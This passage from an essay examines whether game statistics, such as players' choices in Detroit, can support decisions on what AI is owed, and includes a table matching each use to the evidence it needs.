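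Developers have also consulted the public about how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses. It compared their judgements with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and changed some of the Spec's wording. Both exercises were mainly about what an AI should do for people or refuse to do, rather than what people might owe an AI.

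Evidence of public views on that second question comes mostly from surveys, such as those by the AIMS team, Dreksler and colleagues, and the Collective Intelligence Project. None of these laws, welfare measures or consultations appears to have relied on choices from a game. The risk that game statistics will determine what AI is owed therefore lies mostly in the future, though a campaigner or lobbyist could cite a striking percentage at any time.

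### Matching the use to the evidence

Weak evidence can be good enough for a decision that is easy to reverse. A researcher who wrongly suspects that players care about androids' faces loses a few weeks on an experiment, but a legislature that acts on the same mistake could leave a bad law in force for decades.

| Use | Evidence it needs | Whether published game statistics are enough |
|---|---|---|
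| Suggesting questions for research | A surprising pattern in players' choices | Yes |
| Writing a sequel | First choices by the game's own audience | Partly, because the studio needs its unpublished data |
| Learning which features of an AI win sympathy | Scenes that vary those features at random | No |
| Anticipating objections to a product or law | The views and reasons of the people affected | Only as an early hint |
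| Estimating public opinion | A validated question and a representative sample | No |
| Setting rules for AI developers or AI systems | Sound evidence of opinion, expert advice and an ethical argument | No |
| Judging whether a system is sentient | Evidence about the system itself | No, and an opinion poll wouldn't be either |

The same distinctions apply when a company writes down the values of an AI system. Suppose a developer has to decide how its assistant should answer when a user asks whether it can suffer. The finding that 71 per cent of *Detroit* players thought machines could one day develop consciousness does not help, because the answer should depend on the evidence about that assistant. If the developer trained the assistant to repeat the majority's opinion, it would present a poll result as knowledge about itself, and might persuade users who then take part in later polls.

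The developer could still learn from the public by showing a representative group several honest answers and asking what each person understood. If half of them took "nobody knows for certain" to mean that the assistant was secretly in pain, the developer would have a reason to explain the uncertainty better. An interactive story could work well for this test if the researchers assigned the answers at random and asked the players afterwards what they believed.
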